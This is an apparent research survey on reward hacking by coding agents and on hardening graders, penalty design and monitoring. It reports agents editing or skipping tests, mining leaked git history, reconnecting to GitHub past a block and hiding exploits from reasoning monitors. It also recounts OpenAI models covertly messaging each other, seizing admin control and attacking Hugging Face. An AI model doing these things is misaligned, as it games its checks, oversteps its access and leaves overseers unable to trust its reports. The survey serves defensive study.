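Tests are much harder for an agent to change when they run in a separate environment. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own work, runs the tests for each step in a separate container (an isolated software environment) on a copy of the agent's files. The copied files can still contain an exploit, such as the configuration file in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A grader is safer if it takes only the files it needs and supplies its own tests and settings.

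Thaman tested four kinds of hardening, separately and together.

| Change | How it works | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grading scripts and metadata sit near the agent's files | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | Each task has its own file names, or a random code that must appear in the intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader recomputes intermediate results or requires proof that the agent produced them | 4.4% |
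| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the inputs it needs, an output folder and a scratch folder | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The grader runs outside the agent's environment, protects its own files and rejects any output in the wrong format | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Even the most effective single change left more than half of the exploits in place. The reductions from the individual changes add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original exploit rate, so several of the changes must each have been able to stop some of the same exploits. The success rate was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance, so the changes don't seem to have interfered with honest work.

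The baseline was meant to match common practice, so a developer whose environment is already stricter should expect a smaller improvement. Thaman counted exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs. If hardening pushed agents towards exploits the rules don't cover, the true rate is higher than 0.8%.

Hiding the tests can remove more exploits, but it has a drawback. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written descriptions. In one task, the right answer is 2 but a test expects 3. The agents were told to follow the description, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of real software tasks with one wrong test, and on 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other.

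Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks, probably because the tests contain details that the descriptions leave out. Making the tests read-only restored the agents' honest performance and stopped them from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating. But read-only tests can't stop every method. For example, GPT-5 once satisfied two contradictory tests by creating a value that counted as equal to any piece of text. A developer could let the agent read one set of tests and score it on another.

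Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

When a task is based on public code, deleting the visible branches is not enough to remove the official fix from the stored history. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that a copied project can include branches with changes made after the task's starting point. Agents can read those branches directly, or search the storage for changes that no longer belong to any branch. To prevent this, the developer could give the agent a new project containing only the original files, although this also removes history that an honest programmer might use.

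Leaks like this can go unnoticed at first because the model learns to use them during training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) tracked commands such as one that lists every stored change, and reports that a Qwen model used them more as reinforcement learning went on. A rising count of such commands is a useful early warning, even while the model's scores still look plausible.

Some exploits need no special access because the grader accepts the wrong kind of answer, as it did with the lists of labels in the train puzzles. The renaming check that Helff and colleagues used on those puzzles also caught a GPT-5 answer that looked like a general rule but listed particular cars. The check needs only the final answer, so it works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

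Helff and colleagues tested this only on logic puzzles, but the idea applies wherever a developer can change a task in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. For example, renaming every town on a map should not change the length of the shortest route between two of them. This test would catch a program that had stored its answers by town name, but not one that recognised the map by its road lengths, so the developer would have to change the lengths too.

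### Making honest work pay

Some faulty tasks give honest agents almost no chance of credit. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team found training tasks whose instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and others whose tests required a typo in the output. The team built an AI judge to inspect each task's files, and it was better at deciding whether the instructions were clear than whether the tests matched them.

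Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved, so a developer should inspect a task that no agent solves before concluding that it is hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved a Qwen model's results on two coding benchmarks and left a third about the same. The team didn't report whether filtering reduced exploits, but filtering probably would, since Wong and colleagues found that exploits became dominant less often when training problems were easier.

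Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easier tasks, which seems to be the opposite pattern. But this doesn't show that agents ignore the value of honest work, because honest work earns nothing on an impossible task, however easy the original was. As Zhong and colleagues point out, agents may also need longer to understand a complicated project, even just to cheat on it.

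Partial credit can also raise the expected score from honest work. Suppose a task has five parts and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. If only a perfect answer earns credit, its expected score is 33% (0.8⁵). If each part earns a fifth of the credit, its expected score is 80%. If a detected exploit scores zero with no further penalty, the chance of detection needed to make an exploit unprofitable falls from 67% to 20%.

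However, each extra way to earn credit can be exploited. In a medical chat task by Wong and colleagues, the model earned a full point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient, which rewarded it for telling patients what they already believed. The Qwen team had a similar problem with judges that scored web pages from their code and screenshots, because models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this. Partial credit should go to parts of the task that the grader can check by running them. Whether partial credit reduces exploits in practice is largely untested.

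#### Letting agents report a problem

An agent that can't complete a task needs an honest way to stop. Zhong and colleagues told agents to end the run by submitting a set request for human help if they found an error in the task. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option made little difference to Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly lowered scores on the original tasks.

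Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also got mixed results. A similar option greatly reduced exploits by OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok 4, but for the other models it had no effect or slightly increased them. The option worked better in the data entry task than in the coding tasks. When agents could skip a data entry item with an empty description, every model's exploit rate fell below 3% except Grok's, which fell to 7%.

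These options earned the agent no credit. A developer could reward an accurate report, but an agent that gets half a point for any report scores higher on average by giving up whenever its chance of solving the task is below 50%. To avoid this, the developer can include some tasks known to be impossible and give credit for a report only on those. If agents start reporting problems in tasks that other runs solve honestly, the reward is too high or the grader gives it too freely.

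#### Telling agents not to exploit

General instructions not to cheat have often failed. In 2025, METR gave o3 a machine-learning task with several versions of the prompt and counted how often its first response described a plan to exploit the task. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
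| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

METR ran each version only 20 times. The 95% interval for the original prompt is about 58% to 92%, so none of these differences is clear evidence that an instruction helped or hurt. But o3 often planned to exploit the task even when plainly told not to.

More specific instructions can work much better. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on algorithm problems with contradictory tests. All of them told the agent not to modify the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest also told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to write code just to pass it. With this prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. But on the larger software tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from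 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. This reduced the average exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in coding. The researchers note that a developer usually won't know every exploit in advance and so can't forbid them all by name. Removing a known exploit is more reliable than forbidding it. Instructions are most useful where the agent needs the access that makes the exploit possible, or where it would otherwise be unclear what work is acceptable.

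### Setting detection before the penalty

For the exploits that remain, the payoff inequality gives the chance of detection at which an exploit stops paying:

p* = (V − h) ÷ (V + P)

As before, V is the credit for passing, h is the expected score from honest work, and P is the penalty. The table gives p* when a pass is worth 1 point.

| Expected honest score | No penalty | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 9 points |
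|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The harder task needs four times as much detection at every penalty, because an agent that expects an honest attempt to fail has more to gain by cheating. Among tasks that have an honest solution, agents do seem to exploit the harder ones more. Helff and colleagues sorted their puzzles into 20 difficulty levels, and 458 of the 498 lists they found came from the harder half.

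Checking every task at the same rate therefore wastes effort. Suppose half the tasks are easy (h = 0.8) and half are hard (h = 0.2), the penalty is 1 point, and an audit always catches an exploit. Auditing 25% of all tasks checks the easy ones more than necessary and the hard ones too little. Auditing just over 10% of the easy tasks and just over 40% of the hard ones takes almost the same number of audits and makes exploits unprofitable on both.

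#### What large penalties cost

According to the table, a penalty of 9 points makes a detection rate of just 2% to 8% sufficient. This looks like a cheap solution, but it assumes that the grader never penalises honest work. If a monitor wrongly flags a share q of honest attempts, and each flagged attempt loses its credit and pays the penalty, honest work earns:

h − q(h + P)

The chance of detection needed to make an exploit unprofitable rises to:

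p* = [V − h + q(h + P)] ÷ (V + P)

The next table shows the effect when the monitor flags 5% of honest attempts, whether or not they would have passed.

| Honest score before flags | Penalty | Honest score after flags | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.71 | 14.5% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.31 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 9 | −0.26 | 12.6% |

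In the last row, an honest agent would do better to submit nothing. As the penalty grows, the required detection rate falls toward 5%, the false-alarm rate, but never below it. No penalty can make exploits unprofitable if the monitor flags them no more often than honest work.

It makes more sense to measure the monitor's detection and false alarm rates first, then choose the smallest penalty that works. On the hard task, a monitor that catches 60% of exploits with 5% false alarms needs a penalty of only about 0.4 points, and an honest agent's expected score is then 0.17. A monitor that catches 20% needs a penalty of about 4.1 points, which puts the honest agent's expected score slightly below zero. Better detection allows a smaller penalty, so honest agents lose less to false alarms.

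Wong and colleagues made a similar calculation for a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. The model was solving about 35% of the problems honestly when exploits began to take over. Allowing for false alarms, an exploit earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Training against this monitor improved the model's honest performance. Some of their runs with the heaviest penalties lost correct answers, which fits the warning about false alarms.

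These figures are minimums for an agent that knows the odds and compares payoffs. A model that underestimates the risk may still exploit the grader, and the common training algorithm limits the effect of a larger penalty. If scores for honest work fall or agents submit less work after a penalty increase, the developer should examine the false alarms before raising the penalty further.

### Checking whether agents switch to another exploit

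When a monitor catches an exploit during training, METR recommends patching the scoring function instead of punishing the model, because punishment also rewards exploits that the monitor can't see. Likewise, *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* favours fixes that apply to many environments over training against signals that may be fragile. But a patch can fail if the model finds another way to the same answer.

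*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that got around a safeguard during training. The Qwen team had removed each project's branches, tags and links to its online copy so that the agent couldn't look up the official fix. Later in training, the agent learned to reconnect the project to GitHub, which hosts the code, or to download the history again. Cutting off internet access would have stopped this, but the agent needed it to read documentation and install software.

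The team instead blocked any command that combined a project's web address with a network access tool, and told the agent why. When they then read through the runs, they found that the exploits had effectively disappeared. But a rule like this covers only commands that contain the expected words.

*The Verification Horizon* describes what another Qwen model did after the team removed later changes from the history and disabled the internet for tasks that didn't need it. The table compares the pass rates of runs with different kinds of suspicious behaviour.

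| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | – | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team concludes that hardening had made the first three behaviours less rewarding, but that agents still benefited from retrieving a solution. A developer can use a table like this to choose what to fix next, but only as a rough guide. Agents may turn to some of these behaviours mainly on hard tasks, which would lower the pass rate even if the behaviour helped.

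The team then added a monitor that penalised known patterns of cheating during training. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer read a sample of runs and added any new patterns to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three coding benchmarks, and the last row is calculated from the other two.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged exploit | 40.2% | 60.5% |
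| Passed with a flagged exploit | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model passed more tasks honestly, but its total pass rate fell by almost 8 points. A developer who watched only the total might have removed the monitor, thinking it had made the model worse. However, the monitor used in training also counted the exploits, so any exploit it consistently missed would appear in the first row as honest work.

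The Qwen team argues that no fixed grader can stay effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep updating their graders. Experience with both models supports this for open-ended coding with internet access. A grader for a narrow task with a fully specified answer may stay effective much longer.

In a more serious case, Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed after a crash in early July 2026, withdrew the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. They might have found the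 second route even without the patch, but the case shows the risk of resuming training after closing only the known routes.

To check for displacement, the developer can rerun the same tasks after a patch and count each kind of exploit separately, including failed attempts. Suppose agents copied a stored answer in 10% of runs and edited the tests in 2%. If removing the stored answer ends the copying but raises test editing to 8%, the rise in test editing offsets 60% of the drop in copying. A developer who tracked only the total would see a modest improvement, from 12% to 8%, and miss the shift. Someone should also read a sample of passing runs that no rule flagged, since agents may have moved to an exploit that nobody has described.

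### Allowing exploits during training

Developers who can't fix an environment before they need it can use inoculation prompting instead of punishing the remaining exploits. They tell the model during training that exploits are allowed, then leave this instruction out when people use the model. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes several exploits and includes a request that the model use them whenever it can, "because this will help us understand our environments better".

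Inoculation aims to stop the model from learning to exploit in general. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), it links the behaviour to the unusual training prompt, so the behaviour has less influence on what the model does elsewhere. Rogero describes research at Anthropic in which a model that learned to exploit its training tasks also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Inoculation was among the more successful remedies. It also gives the model less reason to hide its exploits, so the developer can find and fix them more easily.

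Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation on two small Qwen models in their arithmetic game. When an instruction pointed to the exploit, both models used the exploit in nearly 100% of training runs. When the researchers removed the instruction, the exploits almost entirely disappeared. But a model that nearly always exploits during training gets little practice at the actual task, so inoculation limits the side effects of a bad grader but doesn't fix the grader.

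*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as only partial protection against exploits learned in reinforcement learning, and notes that part of the benefit may come from using any fixed prompt during training. A fair test would therefore include a model trained with a fixed, neutral prompt. The inoculation prompt also has to bring out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) notes that inoculation tends to be more effective when the prompt does this strongly, and found that its own prompts often failed to do so, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

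*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how the unwanted behaviour can also come back when a later prompt resembles the one from training. A developer should therefore test an inoculated model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that mention exploits, graders and training environments. The tests should also include prompts that forbid the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word to mark the training environment, found that misaligned behaviour often returned even when the prompt said that the model was not in that environment. If the same is true of exploits, telling an inoculated model that they aren't allowed could bring them back.

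## Designing monitoring that catches exploits reliably

A monitor that misses most exploits can still expose a flaw in a grader, because agents tend to use the same flaw repeatedly and the developer only has to catch it once. Penalising each run in which an agent exploits a flaw requires much more reliable detection, and it can teach the model to exploit in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. Monitors are therefore most useful for finding flaws to repair, and developers need a separate way to measure how many exploits their monitors miss.

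### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read an agent's written reasoning as well as its final output and its actions, such as commands and file edits. The reasoning can add a lot. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI model while it trained on coding tasks. The monitored model found two exploits that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests.

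| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both exploits | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Both exploits left distinctive text in the code, so the researchers could count every use with a simple search and compare the monitors' flags with that count. The last column is probably too low, because it treats a flag for any other exploit as a mistake. The 95% may also be too high for subtler exploits, which have no such count. Baker and colleagues knew of few exploits that their monitor had missed, but they hadn't looked systematically for misses.

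Monitors can also read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. The monitor in *hacktrace* does this in a few milliseconds and can flag an exploit before the agent finishes its turn. But *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) found that a strong internal signal isn't always followed by an exploit. Among the Qwen models tested, the one with the strongest average signal exploited less than one trained on a mixture of exploits and ordinary examples.

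### Exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch an exploit only if the agent writes about it. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write before each action, rarely wrote any before the action that counted as cheating. Even in Thaman's benchmark, where 72% of exploits came with a stated rationale, a monitor that looked only for a rationale would have missed the other 28%.

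Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated doesn't catch exploits reliably. The models AISI tested didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action accurately but said it was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. An admission is worth following up, but a denial is weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

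*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting these silent exploits, based on the assumption that an exploit takes less thought than honest work. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning at several points, made it answer immediately each time, and measured how often the answer passed. An agent using an exploit can pass after very little reasoning, while an agent solving the problem needs most of its reasoning to pass.

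Suppose an honest solution passes 0%, 10%, 40% and 100% of the time with a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the reasoning kept, while an exploit passes 90%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the time. The honest solution averages 37.5% and the exploit 97.5%. The actual score is the area under the curve of pass rate against the share of reasoning kept, which captures the same difference. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its score is higher than the model's average before reinforcement learning, when they assume the model wasn't exploiting.

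They compared this method with language models that read the full reasoning, using F1, which combines recall (the share of exploits caught) and precision (the share of flags that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one test, a small Qwen model had learned to copy answers that the researchers had disguised as problem numbers. The truncation method reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while the monitor that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In a similar test with programming problems, the truncation method scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

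The method works only when the agent writes out reasoning that can be cut, and one small model in the study learned to exploit the grader without writing any. The exploit must also be easier than the task. A leaked answer meets that condition, but an exploit may not if it takes a long search to find or if the agent tries it only after failing to solve the task honestly. Extra reasoning effort seems most likely to produce these harder exploits, and the loopholes Wang and colleagues studied were much simpler.

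### Measuring the certainty of detection

Recall is the share of exploits a monitor catches in the runs it reads. The false positive rate is the share of honest runs it flags. In 10,000 runs with a 4% exploit rate, 400 contain an exploit and 9,600 don't. A monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 320 of the runs with exploits and 192 of the honest runs. It misses 80 exploits, and 62.5% of its 512 flags are correct.

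In general, if e is the exploit rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate:

precision = er ÷ [er + (1 − e)f]

Precision falls when exploits become rarer, even if the monitor stays the same.

| Exploit rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 320 | 192 | 62.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

When a developer successfully repairs the grader, exploits become rarer, so a larger share of the monitor's flags are false. At an exploit rate of 0.1%, cutting the false positive rate to 0.2% raises precision from 4% to about 29%, whereas perfect recall would raise it only to about 5%.

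Recall also says nothing about runs the monitor never reads. The certainty of detection is a product:

certainty = P(monitor reads the run) × P(flagged once read) × P(acted on once flagged)

If the monitor reads half the runs and flags 80% of the exploits in them, and reviewers confirm and act on 90% of those flags, an exploit has a 36% chance of being caught and acted on. Flagging 90% of the exploits in the runs it reads would raise this to about 40%, but reading every run would double it to 72%.

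This calculation assumes that exploits are equally common in the runs the monitor skips, which may be wrong. The hacktrace labels at first covered only runs that had passed or changed the visible tests. An audit of the other runs found many failed attempts, and examining those runs more fully added 8,413 exploit attempts, about a quarter of the final total. A monitor that reads only high-scoring runs would miss attempts like these, which can reveal a flaw before an agent manages to exploit it.

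The hacktrace paper also compared monitors trained on exploit attempts with monitors trained only on successful exploits. When agents could edit the tests, most monitors trained on successes gave real attempts lower suspicion scores than honest work on the same problem. A monitor trained on attempts gave the attempts higher scores than the honest work at least 96% of the time.

A monitor's recall can also change with the agent. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow written principles, including one against gaming evaluations, and then gave it reinforcement learning that rewarded exploits. Three Claude monitors were each set to flag 2% of honest runs. On large software tasks, all three caught a smaller share of this model's exploits than of those by a gpt-oss-20b given only the reinforcement learning. The model trained on principles seems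 to have exploited tasks where exploits were harder to spot. Developers should therefore measure recall again for each new model and after any major change in training.

Longer runs can also make detection harder. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites Martin and Roger's finding that leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. This is another reason to measure recall separately at each level of reasoning effort.

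#### Catching an exploit once

A monitor with low recall can still be enough to find a flaw. Suppose it has a 10% chance of catching a particular exploit each time an agent uses it. Over 20 independent runs that use the exploit, the chance of at least one catch is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If catching an exploit leads to a repair of the grader, the exploit stops working in every later run. But a 10% chance of being caught is far too weak a deterrent if the only penalty is losing the credit. An agent that solves the task honestly 80% of the time would still gain from the exploit, because it would keep the credit 90% of the time.

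On average, nine uses of the exploit go unnoticed before the monitor catches one. This may be acceptable in a sealed test environment, where the developer can correct the scores later. But if one use can damage a live system, the developer needs to block the action itself.

The 88% also depends on the catches being independent. A monitor that doesn't recognise an exploit may miss it every time. Suppose the 10% means that the monitor always catches one in ten kinds of exploit and never catches the rest. Twenty runs of one exploit then give the same 10% chance of a catch as a single run. In this case, adding different kinds of monitor helps more than collecting more runs.

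### Telling exploits from honest failures

A high score for poor work can come from an exploit or from ordinary mistakes. Kezendirane built a task that separates the two. An agent matches orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can exploit this score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. But an honest agent can also reach a perfect score while recording the wrong quantities for half the orders, with real evidence for each.

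To label a run, a program replayed it, undid the suspected exploit in the final state, and recalculated the score. If the score fell, the exploit had inflated it. The labels describe what the agent did, so they can't show whether the exploit was deliberate.

Several monitors then read the same 60 runs by a small Llama model, which included 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
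|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked separately about task success and manipulation | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given a checklist of forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, asked separately about task success and manipulation | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the small monitor's prompt mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms. Gemini separated exploits from failures better, but with only 14 attempts, its true recall could be anywhere from 39% to 84%. The fixed rules did best because they checked for exactly the two exploits Kezendirane knew about.

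However, neither the rules nor Gemini flagged any of the 25 runs in which a scripted agent used an exploit that no rule or prompt named. The agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the completed fraction while required orders remained unfinished. Gemini missed this even though its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders and one of its prompts defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

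The small Llama monitor flagged all 25. With the ordinary log, it flagged none of 25 similar honest failures. But every explanation it gave wrongly stated that the agent had removed required orders, so a reviewer who checked the explanation might have dismissed a correct flag. When Kezendirane gave the monitor a more detailed record of the changes, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

This evidence comes from one artificial task with small agents, and a single script produced all the unfamiliar exploits. Still, it supports using fixed rules to catch known exploits and a capable model to look for others, and testing that model on exploits its prompt doesn't describe.

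### Choosing what follows a detection

After a detection, the developer can repair the grader, void the score or penalise the agent. These need different levels of certainty.

| Response | Detection it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the grader | One confirmed catch | Agents switch to another exploit |
| Void the score or drop the run | A catch in each run | Missed exploits still earn credit |
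| Penalise the agent | Frequent catches and few false alarms | The model learns exploits that the monitor misses |

Where possible, the developer should first fix the flaw that allows the exploit. Use of each of the two widespread exploits dropped quickly after Baker and colleagues noticed it and patched the flaw. The developer should also search earlier runs for the same exploit, because it is usually much easier to find once someone has described it. Any score that depended on the exploit is invalid.

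If agents share their work, the developer has to remove the exploit from the shared record as well as void the score, because some of Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

Repairs can still put some pressure on the model. Baker and colleagues point out that if a developer patches only the flaws that the monitor reveals, training can reinforce exploits that use the remaining flaws. They found no evidence of this effect. It is likely to be much weaker than the effect of a direct penalty, but it is a reason to look for exploits by other means as well.

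In training, the equivalent of voiding a score is to drop the run so that the model doesn't learn from it. This seems to work best early on. Khalifa and colleagues removed every exploit from the solutions they used for fine-tuning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. The exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Without this filter, the same model ended up cheating in more than 96% of runs.

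The researchers could identify every exploit in the arithmetic game with certainty. A monitor with 80% recall would have cut the share of exploits in the data from 1.2% to about 0.24%, and nobody has shown whether that would be low enough.

Wong and colleagues tried dropping flagged runs during reinforcement learning, with mixed results. When the monitors read activations, dropping runs stopped the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection, but the model still learned exploits that the monitors had missed from the start. When the monitors were language models, dropping flagged runs worked no better than penalising them.

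A penalty makes the most sense when the developer can't repair the flaw, for example because the agent needs the access that makes the exploit possible. Someone should check a sample of flags before the penalty takes effect, because in the 10,000-run example, an automatic penalty would penalize 192 honest runs.

### When training penalises what the monitor reads

Baker and colleagues tested what happens when a model's reward depends on a monitor that reads its reasoning. They used a less advanced model that could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if its code passed the edited tests but failed the originals, regardless of the monitor's output.

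With ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more but wrote openly about its plans. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another copy that earned its reward only if it passed the tests and didn't trigger the monitor.

The penalty led this agent to cheat less than the first and solve more tasks honestly. But the agent still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. The agent's reasoning described sensible steps for fixing the code, and then it edited a test to always pass. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that cheating had nearly stopped.

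A monitor that also read the agent's actions would have caught exploits this simple more easily. But the experiment shows that an agent can keep using an exploit after the evidence of it is removed from its reasoning.

The researchers also used the monitor only to block finished solutions, allowing up to 32 attempts at each task. Few cheating solutions got through from the agent trained without the penalty, though midway through training the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts. For the agent trained against the monitor, the share of cheating solutions that got through rose quickly about a quarter of the way into training. Blocking solutions kept the monitor useful for the first agent because that agent never learned from the monitor's decisions.

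*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning misleading even when the monitor sees only the outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper offers two remedies that reduce the problem.

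Developers can also expose the reasoning to the grader by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that gave the reward function access to about 8% of the reasoning during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer should check what the grader receives, including during training.

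Wong and colleagues' model wrote no reasoning, but it still learned to get past a language model that judged its code. It surrounded exploits with text that made them look legitimate. The judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second monitor of the same kind may therefore share the first one's weaknesses.

A different kind of monitor, kept out of training, can catch exploits that the training monitor misses. In one hacktrace experiment, training penalised exploits that a simple text classifier detected. By step 240, the classifier missed 339 of 344 exploits, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. A monitor that read the model's activations and played no part in training still flagged 96% of the exploits.

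Training a model against a monitor doesn't always make the monitor unreliable. When hacktrace used its activation monitor as a strong penalty, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the monitor remained accurate. However, those runs were short and used prompts that encouraged shortcuts. Developers who train against a monitor should keep a second, different kind of monitor entirely out of training.

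### Telling less cheating from worse detection

If a monitor flags fewer exploits than before, agents may be cheating less or the monitor may be missing more. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows that the monitor's score can be badly misleading. Zhou and Tao trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems, with a penalty, similar to Wang and colleagues' method, for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning.

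The median suspicion score was zero at the end of all six training runs. However, 9% to 16% of solutions in three runs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, as did 88% to 94% in the other three. In the runs with more cheating, the model had learned to start with generic planning, which delayed the exploit until after the point where the monitor looked for it.

A third monitor, which read activations, worked when Zhou and Tao tested it at the end of the agent's code. It failed during training because it read a different position in the text. Its scores were close to zero from the first recorded step, while the model cheated in at least 95% of its final solutions.

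Suppose the number of flags in the 10,000-run example falls from 512 to about 350. The table shows two possible explanations, and the flag count alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

| | Less cheating | Worse detection |
|---|---|---|
| True exploit rate | 2% | 4% |
| Monitor's recall | 80% | 40% |
| Flags in 10,000 runs | 356 | 352 |
| Seeded exploits caught, out of 100 | about 80 | about 40 |
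| Missed exploits in a random 500 unflagged runs | about 2 | about 12 |

A developer can estimate a monitor's recall by mixing seeded runs, which are known to contain an exploit, in with ordinary ones and measuring the share of seeded runs that the monitor flags. If it catches 80 out of 100, the 95% interval is 71% to 87%, and if it catches 40, the interval is 31% to 50%, so 100 seeded runs are enough to tell these two cases apart. Seeded runs should go through the same process as real ones, which would have revealed at once that Zhou and Tao's activation monitor was reading the wrong position.

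Seeded exploits measure recall only for the kinds of exploit someone thought to include. Kezendirane's capable monitor caught every scripted example of known exploits and none of the unfamiliar ones. Exploits written for a test can also differ from those that emerge in training. In a biography-writing task, one monitor built by Wong and colleagues caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data, but only about 30% of the exploits the model later developed. The developer should keep adding real exploits from recent runs to the seeded set.

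In a blind audit, people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs without knowing which are which. The flags are hidden because reviewers may read a run less carefully if they know the monitor has cleared it. Audits can find kinds of exploit that nobody thought to seed, but they need large samples when misses are rare. If 0.1% of unflagged runs contain an exploit, a random sample of 500 unflagged runs has a 61% chance of containing no exploits.

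Reviewers make mistakes too, so it helps to include some tasks where a program can check whether the agent used an exploit, as Baker and colleagues did by restoring the original tests. Researchers can measure the exploit rate on these tasks without a monitor.

Developers can also check a monitor against reports from people who work with the agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately. But employees mostly report what they notice, so the monitor's recall for less visible exploits could be much lower.
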